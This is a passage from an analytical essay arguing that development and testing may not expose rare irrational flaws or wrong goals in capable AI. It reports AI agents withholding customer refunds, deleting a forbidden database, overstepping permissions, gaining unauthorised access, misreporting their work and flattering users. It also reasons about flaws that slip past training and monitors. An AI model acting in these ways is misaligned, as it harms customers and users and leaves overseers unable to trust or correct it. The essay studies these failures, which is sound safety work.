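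This objection is a strong reason not to treat KataGo as a small superintelligence, but KataGo still shows that superhuman performance doesn't require a sound grasp of the basics. It played an enormous number of games at a superhuman level without learning to protect a ring of stones, because opponents in ordinary play rarely exploited the weakness. A general system could have similar gaps in knowledge it rarely uses. It would have more ways to discover them, but that only helps if it applies what it knows to its own decisions, which people who understand bias well often fail to do.

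### Breakdowns in simulated businesses

Language models have much broader knowledge than KataGo, so their failures answer part of this objection. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent ordered drinks and snacks, set prices, restocked the machine and paid a small daily fee. Each task is simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs.

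Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, started each of its five runs with $500 and finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a human who tried the job once. But in its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with less than $500. In the most famous breakdown, the model tried to restock the machine before its order had arrived. When this failed, it announced that it had closed the business, which the simulation didn't allow. It then tried to report the daily $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

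Every model Backlund and Petersson tested failed badly in some runs. The models misread delivery dates, forgot their orders, or got stuck in pointless loops from which they rarely recovered. The researchers found no clear connection between these failures and when a model's working memory filled up, so full memory probably doesn't explain all of them.

Misreading a delivery date is ordinary incompetence. Contacting the FBI over the daily fee is a much better example of irrationality. The model could have explained what a daily fee is, and in its other runs it paid the fee without complaint. The simulation also kept sending it messages, which was evidence that the business was still open. One early mistake seems to have shaped how it interpreted everything afterwards. Unlike Loosemore's nanny, however, it didn't stay competent at the rest of its work, and it was fairly harmless because it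 stopped selling anything.

Newer models do much better. Andon Labs extended the test to a full simulated year in Vending-Bench 2, and by the end of 2025 the best models were making several thousand dollars over the year, which they couldn't have done if they reliably collapsed after a few weeks. But a good average can hide occasional breakdowns, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test with several sites, makes the related criticism that a final balance is little help in explaining why an agent succeeded or failed. Other newer tests, such as *CEO-Bench* (2026), have agents run other kinds of simulated business.

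Some newer misbehavior also looks less confused. Andon Labs reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had promised refunds to customers and then deliberately withheld them to keep the money. The agent had been told to make as much money as it could, so cheating customers was an effective way to pursue its goal rather than a breakdown.

### Whether general intelligence requires consistency

AI systems vary in which tasks they can do and how often they succeed. Ord mentions simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly but models fail, and routine mathematics that takes people a very long time but models almost no time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software and found similar rates of progress in many areas but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

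Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks that such unevenness disqualifies a system from being an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Firstpost, he calls today's models "jagged" because they can win medals at the mathematical Olympiad but still make simple mistakes in school mathematics. Analytics India Magazine reported after GPT-5's release that he said such mistakes "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system" and that current systems lack consistency. He also denied that they have PhD-level intelligence. Windows Central quotes him as saying that a general intelligence should perform at that level "across the board".

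Hassabis could be describing how he uses the term AGI. But a company that wants a machine to write software or break into computer networks doesn't need it to get school mathematics right every time, and may not care whether it counts as AGI.

Hassabis could also be predicting that whatever makes machines fully general will make them consistent too. He thinks more data and computing power won't be enough, and that researchers still need breakthroughs in reasoning, planning and memory. If those breakthroughs let a system check its own work and learn from its failures, they might well remove many of the lapses described here. That would support Loosemore's argument, but only if the breakthroughs arrive before people give uneven systems a great deal of power. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a useful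 assistant, because somebody checks its work. Companies already use agents like this, sometimes with nobody checking. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database even though its instructions had forbidden it.

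## Whether development would expose and stop an irrational design

Even if a mind can be brilliant and occasionally irrational, its developers will work with it for a long time before it can outwit them. Loosemore thought this ruled out the nanny with its dopamine drips, because a machine that ignored evidence would have kept failing throughout its development.

He described two ways the problem would come to light. In his 2015 essay, engineers who get close to building a human-level logical system have it help redesign itself. Long before it has access to any dopamine, it points out that its reasoning engine contains a contradiction and recommends a different design. In the comments, he said developers of the swarm systems he preferred would raise the AI "from a baby state up to adulthood", keeping its motivation in line with their intentions throughout and looking for deviations.

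### The argument in steps

The development argument rests on six premises:

1. The flaw affects many subjects, and not only the one where it would be catastrophic.
2. It appears before the system is powerful.
3. The developers notice it.
4. They recognise that it is serious.
5. They remove its cause and not only its symptoms.
6. If they can't, they stop, or the flaw itself prevents further progress.

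Loosemore doesn't need all six at once. If the flaw is bad enough to stall the system, nobody has to notice it. He mostly relied on this case, because he thought the contradiction would paralyse a logical system before it became intelligent enough to threaten anyone. If the flaw doesn't stall the system, the developers have to notice it, take it seriously, and either fix it or give up on the design.

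Developers can be good at each step of finding and handling flaws and still leave many unresolved. Suppose they notice 90% of flaws, take 90% of those seriously, and fix 90% of those. When a fix fails, they abandon the design 90% of the time. They then deal with about 80% of all flaws, either by fixing them or by abandoning the design (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99). If ten flaws appear during development and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the developers deal with all ten is about 11%.

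These figures are invented, and most of the surviving flaws would probably be harmless. Loosemore could also say that the dangerous ones are much easier to catch than the average bug, because a proposal to bottle the human race would alarm everyone who heard it. But a flaw that would be glaring in a superintelligence might look minor, or not show at all, in the weaker system that developers can examine.

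### What training removes

The strongest version of the argument doesn't depend on engineers noticing the flaw. Developers train a network by adjusting it to raise its score, and a habit of ignoring evidence lowers the score because the system writes programs that don't run, loses games, and makes bad predictions. Training therefore tends to weaken the habit. On this view, a very capable system must already have lost most of its irrational habits, because it couldn't have become so capable with them.

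This is a good argument about errors that reduce performance, but a commenter on Loosemore's essay pointed out that a wrong goal doesn't have to reduce it. If only the "supergoal", the goal at the top of the system, is wrong, and everything else works well to achieve it, the system "won't stumble along the way". The commenter thought a wrong goal was quite different from most errors of reasoning, because it wouldn't prevent the AI from taking over the world.

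Yudkowsky's smiley machine, for example, behaves just like a well-meaning machine while it is weak. It earns the same score, so training makes it more skillful without changing its goal.

Loosemore answered the commenter by proposing a check. Whenever a plan might force people to do something, the AI would ask them about it, everyone on the planet if necessary, and drop the plan for anyone who objected. The commenter replied that the AI would need the right concept of "forcing". Its concept might agree with ours on a long list of examples and still differ in some important way, so developers looking for deviations as the AI matured might see none.

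Loosemore thought this couldn't happen in a system built from enough weak constraints, because such systems would converge on the same concepts and leave no nasty surprises. He said he was working on a mathematical proof but didn't have one yet. The commenter suggested testing a system in a series of unfamiliar contexts to gain some confidence that its concepts would hold up. That seems a better basis for trust than an unfinished proof, although the developers would still have to choose the contexts.

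Irrationality, unlike a wrong goal, lowers a system's performance. But it does so only in situations where the irrationality appears, and training may rarely include them. Suppose a system can score between 0 and 1 on each training task. The table compares three flaws, using made-up numbers.

| Flaw | Share of training tasks affected | Score lost on each | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
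| Ignores evidence on every subject | 5% | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Ignores evidence only when people object to a plan it has already begun | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Wrong goal that calls for the same actions as the right one during training | None | 0 | 0 |

Training changes a network roughly in proportion to how much each change would improve the average score. It therefore pushes about 10,000 times as hard to correct the broad habit as to correct the narrow one, even though the narrow one ruins every task it affects. In practice, training is almost as unlikely to correct irrationality confined to very rare situations as it is to correct a wrong goal.

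Loosemore's best reply is that the table treats two flaws as separate when they may have a single cause. If ignoring evidence is one general habit, then training on ordinary tasks will weaken it everywhere, and the system will also behave better when people object to its plans. He may be right about some flaws. But good judgment in common situations doesn't always carry over to rare ones. People who are quick to see bias in others often can't see it in themselves, and KataGo played superhuman Go for years without learning to protect a ring of stones.

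Loosemore asks why the machine would ignore an inconvenient truth "on only this one occasion". One possible answer is that this occasion is unlike any other. The machine has never before had the power to override everyone, and it may never have had to judge an objection to a plan that large.

Developers can counter this by deliberately including rare situations in training. If one training task in a thousand is a scenario in which people object to a plan halfway through, the pressure to correct the narrow flaw becomes a thousand times stronger. But developers have to think of the situation first, and their scenarios have to resemble real cases.

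One commenter on the essay thought that only a very unusual bug would make a machine act against its own information yet leave it able to do complicated things. The commenter argued that most bugs just make a system worse, and that many failures are harmless, such as crashing or printing an endless string of ones. Another replied that subtly wrong answers far outnumber exactly right ones.

As developers remove the flaws that visibly damage a design's performance, flaws that leave performance intact make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 flaws, 990 of which visibly damage its performance. If the developers remove 99% of the visible flaws and none of the others, about ten of each kind remain. The share of flaws that leave performance intact has then risen from 1% to about half.

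### Noticing a flaw and taking it seriously

So far, "performance" has meant success at what the developers want, but in practice they train on whatever they can measure. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

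OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account a few days later. In part of the company's training, the model writes responses, several reward signals are used to rate them, and the highly rated kinds of response become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

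Training for performance therefore didn't remove this flaw, and probably helped to create it. Users in a small trial before the launch seemed to like the new version, so by that measure its flattery counted as an improvement.

OpenAI had a chance to catch the sycophancy before launch. Experienced staff talk to each model before it is released, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said the new version felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it lists sycophancy in its published guidelines as something models should avoid. It also had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

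Managers gave good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease. This was mainly a failure of premise 4, that developers recognise a flaw as serious. The testers had noticed something but hadn't identified it, and the good results reassured the company. OpenAI later called the decision wrong and said it would treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other measures look good.

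OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Loosemore's argument requires developers to catch such a flaw during development, but millions of people may have used this version before OpenAI responded.

The sycophantic model had learned to please people, and it did, so its flaw looks more like a mildly wrong goal than irrationality. This makes it a good example of the commenter's objection, but less useful for judging how well developers would detect a system that acted against its own evidence.

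Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) details three faults in the software and hardware that run its Claude models. These faults made some answers worse between August and early September of that year. They were not faults in the models' reasoning, but they still show how well a company can tell that its AI is malfunctioning.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. When it began on 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of that model's requests, so an evaluation of 1,000 questions through the same servers would have included only about eight misrouted requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4's requests. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English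 questions, or obvious errors into computer code.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its evaluations hadn't captured the problems users described because, the company said, Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Loosemore expected an intelligent machine to notice its errors and correct them. Claude's ability to do this made the faults less harmful, but also harder to find. If a system repairs 95% of its lapses before anyone sees the result, its developers see only 5% of them. They may conclude that it rarely goes wrong, when it goes wrong 20 times as often as they think and relies heavily on correcting itself. This reliance would matter a great deal in a situation where the system couldn't correct its lapses.

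Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and more continuous checks. The following spring, users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, complained for six weeks before the company resolved the causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes caused the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so people described very different symptoms. The underlying model hadn't changed. Better evaluations may have helped with other problems, but they didn't prevent another confusing investigation.

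### Flaws that arrive late

Today's AI systems can acquire faults after release. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training, and one of them introduced the sycophancy that forced its withdrawal. Anthropic's faults came from changes to how it ran models already in use. The word "childhood" suggests instead that a machine's character forms early and stays with it, so any fault in the adult must have been present in the child. Loosemore's 2012 essay makes this assumption explicit by describing an AI that "is (and always has been, during its development)" confused.

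A system can behave well for years, earn its developers' trust, and then go wrong because they improved it. This counts against premise 2, that the flaw appears before the system is powerful. Some flaws may also depend on abilities that earlier versions lacked, so nobody could have seen them sooner.

When a flaw appears late, developers can compare the system with an earlier version. OpenAI could tell that GPT-4o had become more sycophantic because the previous version had been less so, and it could restore that version. If a system had been subtly irrational from the beginning, its developers would have no rational version to compare it with or return to, and they might mistake its oddities for the normal behavior of such systems.

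### Removing the cause

Premise 5 is that developers remove the cause of a flaw and not only its symptoms. Anthropic's third fault shows how hard it can be to tell whether they have removed the cause.

A language model writes by choosing among the most probable next *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its system sometimes dropped the most probable token on one type of chip, in a setting where it should always have chosen that token. Engineers added a workaround, and the symptom went away.

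In August 2025, they traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision and so could produce different results for which token was most probable. They rewrote the code to fix this and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The workaround had accidentally hidden this fault for months.

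The deeper fault appeared or disappeared depending on irrelevant details, including whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact method and accepted a slight loss of efficiency.

These skilled engineers mistook one cause for another even though they were working on ordinary code, which people can read line by line. Nobody can read a trained network that way. Developers usually correct unwanted behavior by training the network on examples of it, then check that the behavior has stopped. But it can stop even if the underlying tendency remains, because the network may have learned to behave well only in similar examples. KataGo's weakness survived two rounds of this kind of training.

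OpenAI's first response to the sycophancy treated only the symptoms. Late on the Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm until it could restore the old version. Restoring the old version then removed the flaw without anyone having to understand it fully. Going back to an old version is a good remedy when it is available, but it also gives up whatever the update had improved, so a company that wants those improvements still has to find the cause.

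Loosemore suggested adding more and more sanity checks, until checking becomes most of what the system does. A sanity check usually blocks a bad conclusion without changing whatever produced it. That may be enough for safety if the check always works. But it can also hide the problem, as the December workaround did, and the bad conclusions will return if someone later removes the check.

### Stopping

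If developers can't fix a flaw, they can still decline to release the system. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to proceed with tasks without asking for permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

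This is close to what Loosemore expected developers to do. OpenAI noticed the flaw before release, took it seriously, and gave up a product it was about to sell. After the sycophancy episode, the company promised to block launches over bad behavior even when its other measures looked good. It didn't have to make that harder choice here, because GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly on the company's tests of *alignment*, or how well a model does what people want. Still, commercial pressure didn't stop the company from acting on a bad result.

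However, the flaw did not halt the model's progress by itself, although Premise 6 allows for flaws that do. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports this greater ability alongside "higher levels of deception".

Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off that may explain why. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain says a model should stay within its scope but also avoid "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. An agent that looks for another way when something blocks it will finish more tasks, but sometimes the obstacle is a limit that its users or developers wanted it to respect. If training rewards finishing the task and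 doesn't reliably detect when the agent oversteps such limits, it can strengthen both persistence and overreach.

As with the sycophantic GPT-4o, it isn't obvious that the model was irrational. If it put finishing tasks above almost everything else, ignoring limits and hiding that it had done so might have served its aim well. Its behavior was closer to an irrational episode if it was trying to follow its instructions and overlooked them under pressure. OpenAI could reject the model without deciding which was true, but knowing would help it remove the cause.

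The decision came after OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed over the summer that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models the week before. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that companies didn't yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems.

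The pause was brief. On 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model for complex professional work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

Without internet access, a model in training can do less damage outside its training environment, but this doesn't show that it would respect the same limits if it had access. OpenAI may well have changed the model's behavior too, and the release of GPT-6.2 suggests that the company thought it was good enough. Some of the extra precautions around the new model also restrict it from outside. InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) mentions wider monitoring and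 stricter filters for dangerous requests.

Premise 6 requires more than cancelling one release. If a flaw can't be removed, the developers and everyone else who might build a similar system have to hold off indefinitely. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public. Seven weeks may have been long enough to fix the problem, but if a flaw took seven years to fix, developers would find it much harder to wait.

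### From these cases to a superintelligence

Developers found all of these flaws, some before release and others only afterwards, and acted on them within days or weeks. This is encouraging, but published cases include only flaws that someone has found, so they can't show what fraction of flaws developers catch. Tests can't fully measure that fraction either, because a flaw may be too rare to appear in any practical number of them.

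The cases count against a strong version of the development argument, in which serious flaws always hold a system back. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessors but less honest and less careful about its limits. But none of these systems is a superintelligence, so Loosemore can reply that his argument doesn't yet apply to them. An agent that only has to work for a few hours can succeed despite habits that would ruin a ten-year plan. Perhaps such habits have to disappear before a machine can run a company, let alone outwit humanity.

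Development would probably expose and stop any irrational habit that keeps interrupting the system's work. It is less likely to stop overreach and concealment, because both would be useful to a machine trying to outwit humanity. It could also miss an irrational habit that appears in only a few situations, since a ten-year plan might not depend on those situations until its last step.

The developers' remedies also depended on having control. Nothing prevented OpenAI from restoring the old GPT-4o. User complaints helped Anthropic find its faults, and the company had time to investigate while its service kept running. If a system is much more capable than its developers and has reason to keep its current goal, they may not be able to withdraw it, and catching a flaw a few days after release would then be of little use.

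On the other hand, developers of a future system may have much better help. Loosemore imagined engineers having the AI help redesign itself, and something like this has begun. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. PYMNTS reports that AI systems did 26% of Anthropic's own AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

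An AI assistant could check far more of a system's behavior than human testers can, and it might recognize sycophancy where they only sensed a problem. But in Loosemore's version, the AI has to report a flaw in its own reasoning. It can do that only if the flaw doesn't impair its judgment of itself and its goal gives it a reason to tell anyone. A separately trained reviewer would be less likely to have the same blind spot, unless developers trained both with the same data and reward signals.

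## What tests and certificates can show about rare failures

Developers can't count on noticing every flaw, but they could refuse to give an AI system serious power until somebody has certified it. Certification is a formal finding, based on tests and other evidence, that a system meets a stated standard. People trust their lives to it when they board an aircraft or have an operation. If every AI system had to be certified at human level before anyone made it more powerful, a machine as confused as the nanny with its dopamine drips might fail, depending on what the certificate means and how often the confusion shows.

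### What "human level" could mean

The certificate might mean that the system has passed exams written for people, and language models have passed many of these. But an exam asks at most a few hundred questions, so the examiners have to infer how the candidate would handle the rest of the subject. You can safely assume that a student who can solve Olympiad problems can do school mathematics, but the same assumption fails for language models, as Hassabis complained.

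It might instead mean that the system makes mistakes no more often than people do. That is a modest requirement in some professions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of surgery, where people are so prone to failure that even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. But a robot with the same error rate as surgeons could still be more dangerous. Hospitals have had a long time to learn which mistakes surgeons make and how to catch them, and the robot might make mistakes that nobody is looking for.

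The system might instead have to meet an engineering standard, which sets a maximum failure rate or lists practices the system's makers must follow. For the most dangerous equipment, the maximum rate is far lower than any person could achieve. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A claim that a system is "human level" must therefore specify the tasks, conditions and kinds of failure it covers.

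### Why a licence works for people

Suppose a learner makes 200 decisions that could have been dangerous during a driving test of less than an hour, and gets all of them right. This record alone can't rule out that she makes a dangerous mistake in one decision out of 70, as the statistics below explain, and that rate would make her an unsafe driver. The examiner still passes her because he also relies on the great deal he already knows about people.

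Human abilities come in familiar bundles. A person who can read road signs and judge gaps in traffic can almost certainly tell a child from a paper bag, even if no one has checked. Such inferences are much riskier with machines. KataGo beat professionals at Go but sometimes failed to protect a ring of stones, which anyone who watched those wins would have assumed it could do.

The examiner also benefits from more than a century of experience with bad driving. Governments know that people drive worse when drunk, exhausted, very young or short-sighted, and have written rules about each. Littlewood and Strigini describe the statistical form of this reasoning, in which you treat a new product as one member of a population whose record you know. Your forecast can be wrong because you have seen only a sample of that population, or because the new product doesn't belong to it. They point out that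 nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so nobody can say how much one program's good record should count in favor of the next.

Even a perfect record for the developer's methods would not help much. Suppose a company has built *n* systems and all of them met the standard. If you know nothing else about the company, and treat each system as an independent trial, the probability that the next one will also meet it is

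(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

After five successes, this is 6/7, which leaves a one in seven chance that the sixth system falls short.

Finally, one person makes far fewer decisions than an AI system can, so a rare flaw is less likely to show. A doctor who makes 50 decisions a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years will make 500,000 decisions. If she has a strange flaw that affects one decision in ten million, there is a 95% chance that she will retire before it shows. If an AI system with the same flaw makes a billion decisions a day, it will go wrong about 100 times a day. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, whereas the doctor's colleagues probably have different flaws from hers.

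Even among people, licensing doesn't prevent every disaster. In 2015, a licensed co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew a Germanwings airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Society accepts this small risk from each pilot partly because each pilot flies only one aircraft at a time.

### The rule of three

Without that background knowledge, an examiner has to rely on the test results. Suppose that a system fails each test with probability *p*, and that the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, we can set this to 5%:

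(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, you can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, that limit is 1%. To say with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, you need about 3 million clean tests. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The probability that this system's failure rate is below the limit also depends on what you believed before the tests, so it may not be 95%.

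Even a system ten times better than the one-in-a-million standard may not pass. If it fails once in ten million decisions, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million tests. After a single failure, its makers would need about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same claim. If they fix the fault, then strictly speaking they have to start counting again, because they now have a different system.

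For a widely used system that takes a billion actions a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means about 1,000 failures daily. To show with the same confidence that the system fails no more than once a day, its makers would need 3 billion clean tests.

### Which flaws survive development

Development is also a long, if less orderly, test. Suppose a system makes a million decisions under observation before release, and someone would notice any failure. The table shows the chance that a flaw stays hidden through all million decisions, and how often it would appear after release if the system makes a billion decisions a day.

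| How often the flaw causes a failure | Chance of no failure in a million decisions | Failures per day in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 decisions | Less than 1 in 10^4,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 22,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 |

Loosemore is right about the top row. A machine that ignored inconvenient truths in one decision out of a hundred could not get through its development unnoticed. But if a flaw appears only once in ten million decisions, nine out of ten machines that have it would make the same million decisions without showing it, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the flaw is absent.

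Software engineers see this pattern when they debug ordinary programs. They tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

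In one study of some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A customer with one machine could ignore such a fault. But if 5,000 customers run the same program, each of these faults will cause about one error a year somewhere, and the program may contain hundreds of them. In some large systems, engineers eventually reached a point where another repair was as likely to make the program less reliable as more reliable.

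### A billion hours

Aviation engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before AI developers did. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. The limit is this strict because an airliner has many critical systems, and airlines fly many aircraft for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini report that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system over 30 years.

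In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for a single failure, which is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

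Engineers had hoped to avoid this wait by extrapolating. A program's failure rate falls as they fix bugs, and a *reliability growth model* fits a curve to past failure rates to predict future ones. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one, the failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six stages of debugging. The fitted curve predicted that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard required for flight, and that the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

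Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what you should believe after a long period without failures. For an observer who starts out completely ignorant, and a system whose failures arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of surviving a further time *t* after a clean period *t*₀ is

*t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. If we apply the formula to decisions, a system that has made a million without a failure has only about one chance in a thousand of making the next billion without one.

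An observer who already had good reason to trust the system could be much more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the tests would then add little to that confidence. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, you must more or less believe it before you begin.

Loosemore's argument can be understood as a case for starting with strong trust in a system before testing it. If rationality is consistent across situations, good behavior in ordinary situations is evidence about behavior in extraordinary ones too, and a modest number of tests is enough. But nearly all of the confidence then depends on his theory. Littlewood and Strigini say that such strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, and Loosemore hadn't finished his proof.

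Very reliable machines may still be possible. According to Littlewood and Strigini, telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. People knew how reliable the switches were because so many had been running for so long. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if engineers built a system that met the billion-hour standard, they wouldn't know it did until people had used it for a very long time. Similarly, a superintelligence might never act irrationally, but its makers might have no way of knowing that in advance.

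### What aviation certificates certify

Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft software. The billion-hour requirement formally excluded software faults. Numerical limits on the probability of software errors were considered for the industry's main guidelines but left out, because no available method was thought to give trustworthy results. The guidelines instead describe good practice and the documents developers should produce.

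Littlewood and Strigini unkindly summarized this position as requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove it, and then using another method that is insufficient. Some readers called this a caricature. Others took the argument as a defence of the guidelines, because demanding a proof that nobody can give is pointless.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-critical electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

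Someone who proposes to certify an AI system might therefore mean that its developers followed the recommended procedures. That could be a useful requirement, and airliners built under such rules have been very safe. But people trust those rules partly because of decades of flights. Nobody has a comparable record for procedures meant to produce a rational superintelligence. A certificate from a respectable authority doesn't supply one. In 2001, for example, a radiotherapy machine that American regulators had certified gave patients in Panama fatal overdoses because its software was badly engineered.

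### Whether AI is easier to test

Butler and Finelli found one exception to their argument: systems that make decisions rarely but can be tested quickly on each one. Engineers can test a long working life's worth of decisions on such a system in a much shorter time. A controller that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need a little over a year of testing. They considered this exception irrelevant to flight control, which has to respond about ten times a second.

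Language models are better suited to this kind of testing because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, which makes 3 million short conversations practical. Longer tasks are harder to repeat that often. Running an eight-hour task 3 million times would take 24 million hours, or 100 days for 10,000 copies working around the clock, and running a ten-year plan that many times is impossible.

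Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was a failure. People can't read 3 million conversations carefully, so developers use another model as the judge. If it wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand, people have to check about 3,000 false alarms to find what may be a single real failure. If the judge misses a fifth of real failures at random, the developer can make up for it by running a quarter more tests. But if the judge has the same blind spot as the system, it will miss every failure of that type, and more tests won't help.

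Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They thought that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive testing feasible in simulation, so it had become more important to ask whether the test itself could be trusted, including the equipment that runs it and the program that marks the answers. They also denied having set a fixed limit on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate, though other writers had credited them with limits of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They thought it absurd to apply one limit to every system, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

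### How far a car must drive

Self-driving cars are one of the easier cases, because everyone agrees on what counts as a fatal crash and governments know how often human drivers have one. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains a calculation from a 2016 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. To show with 95% confidence that they cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would still have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

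Measuring the cars' death rate would allow a better comparison with people than showing that it is below some limit. Estimating the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 recorded deaths. At the rate above, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

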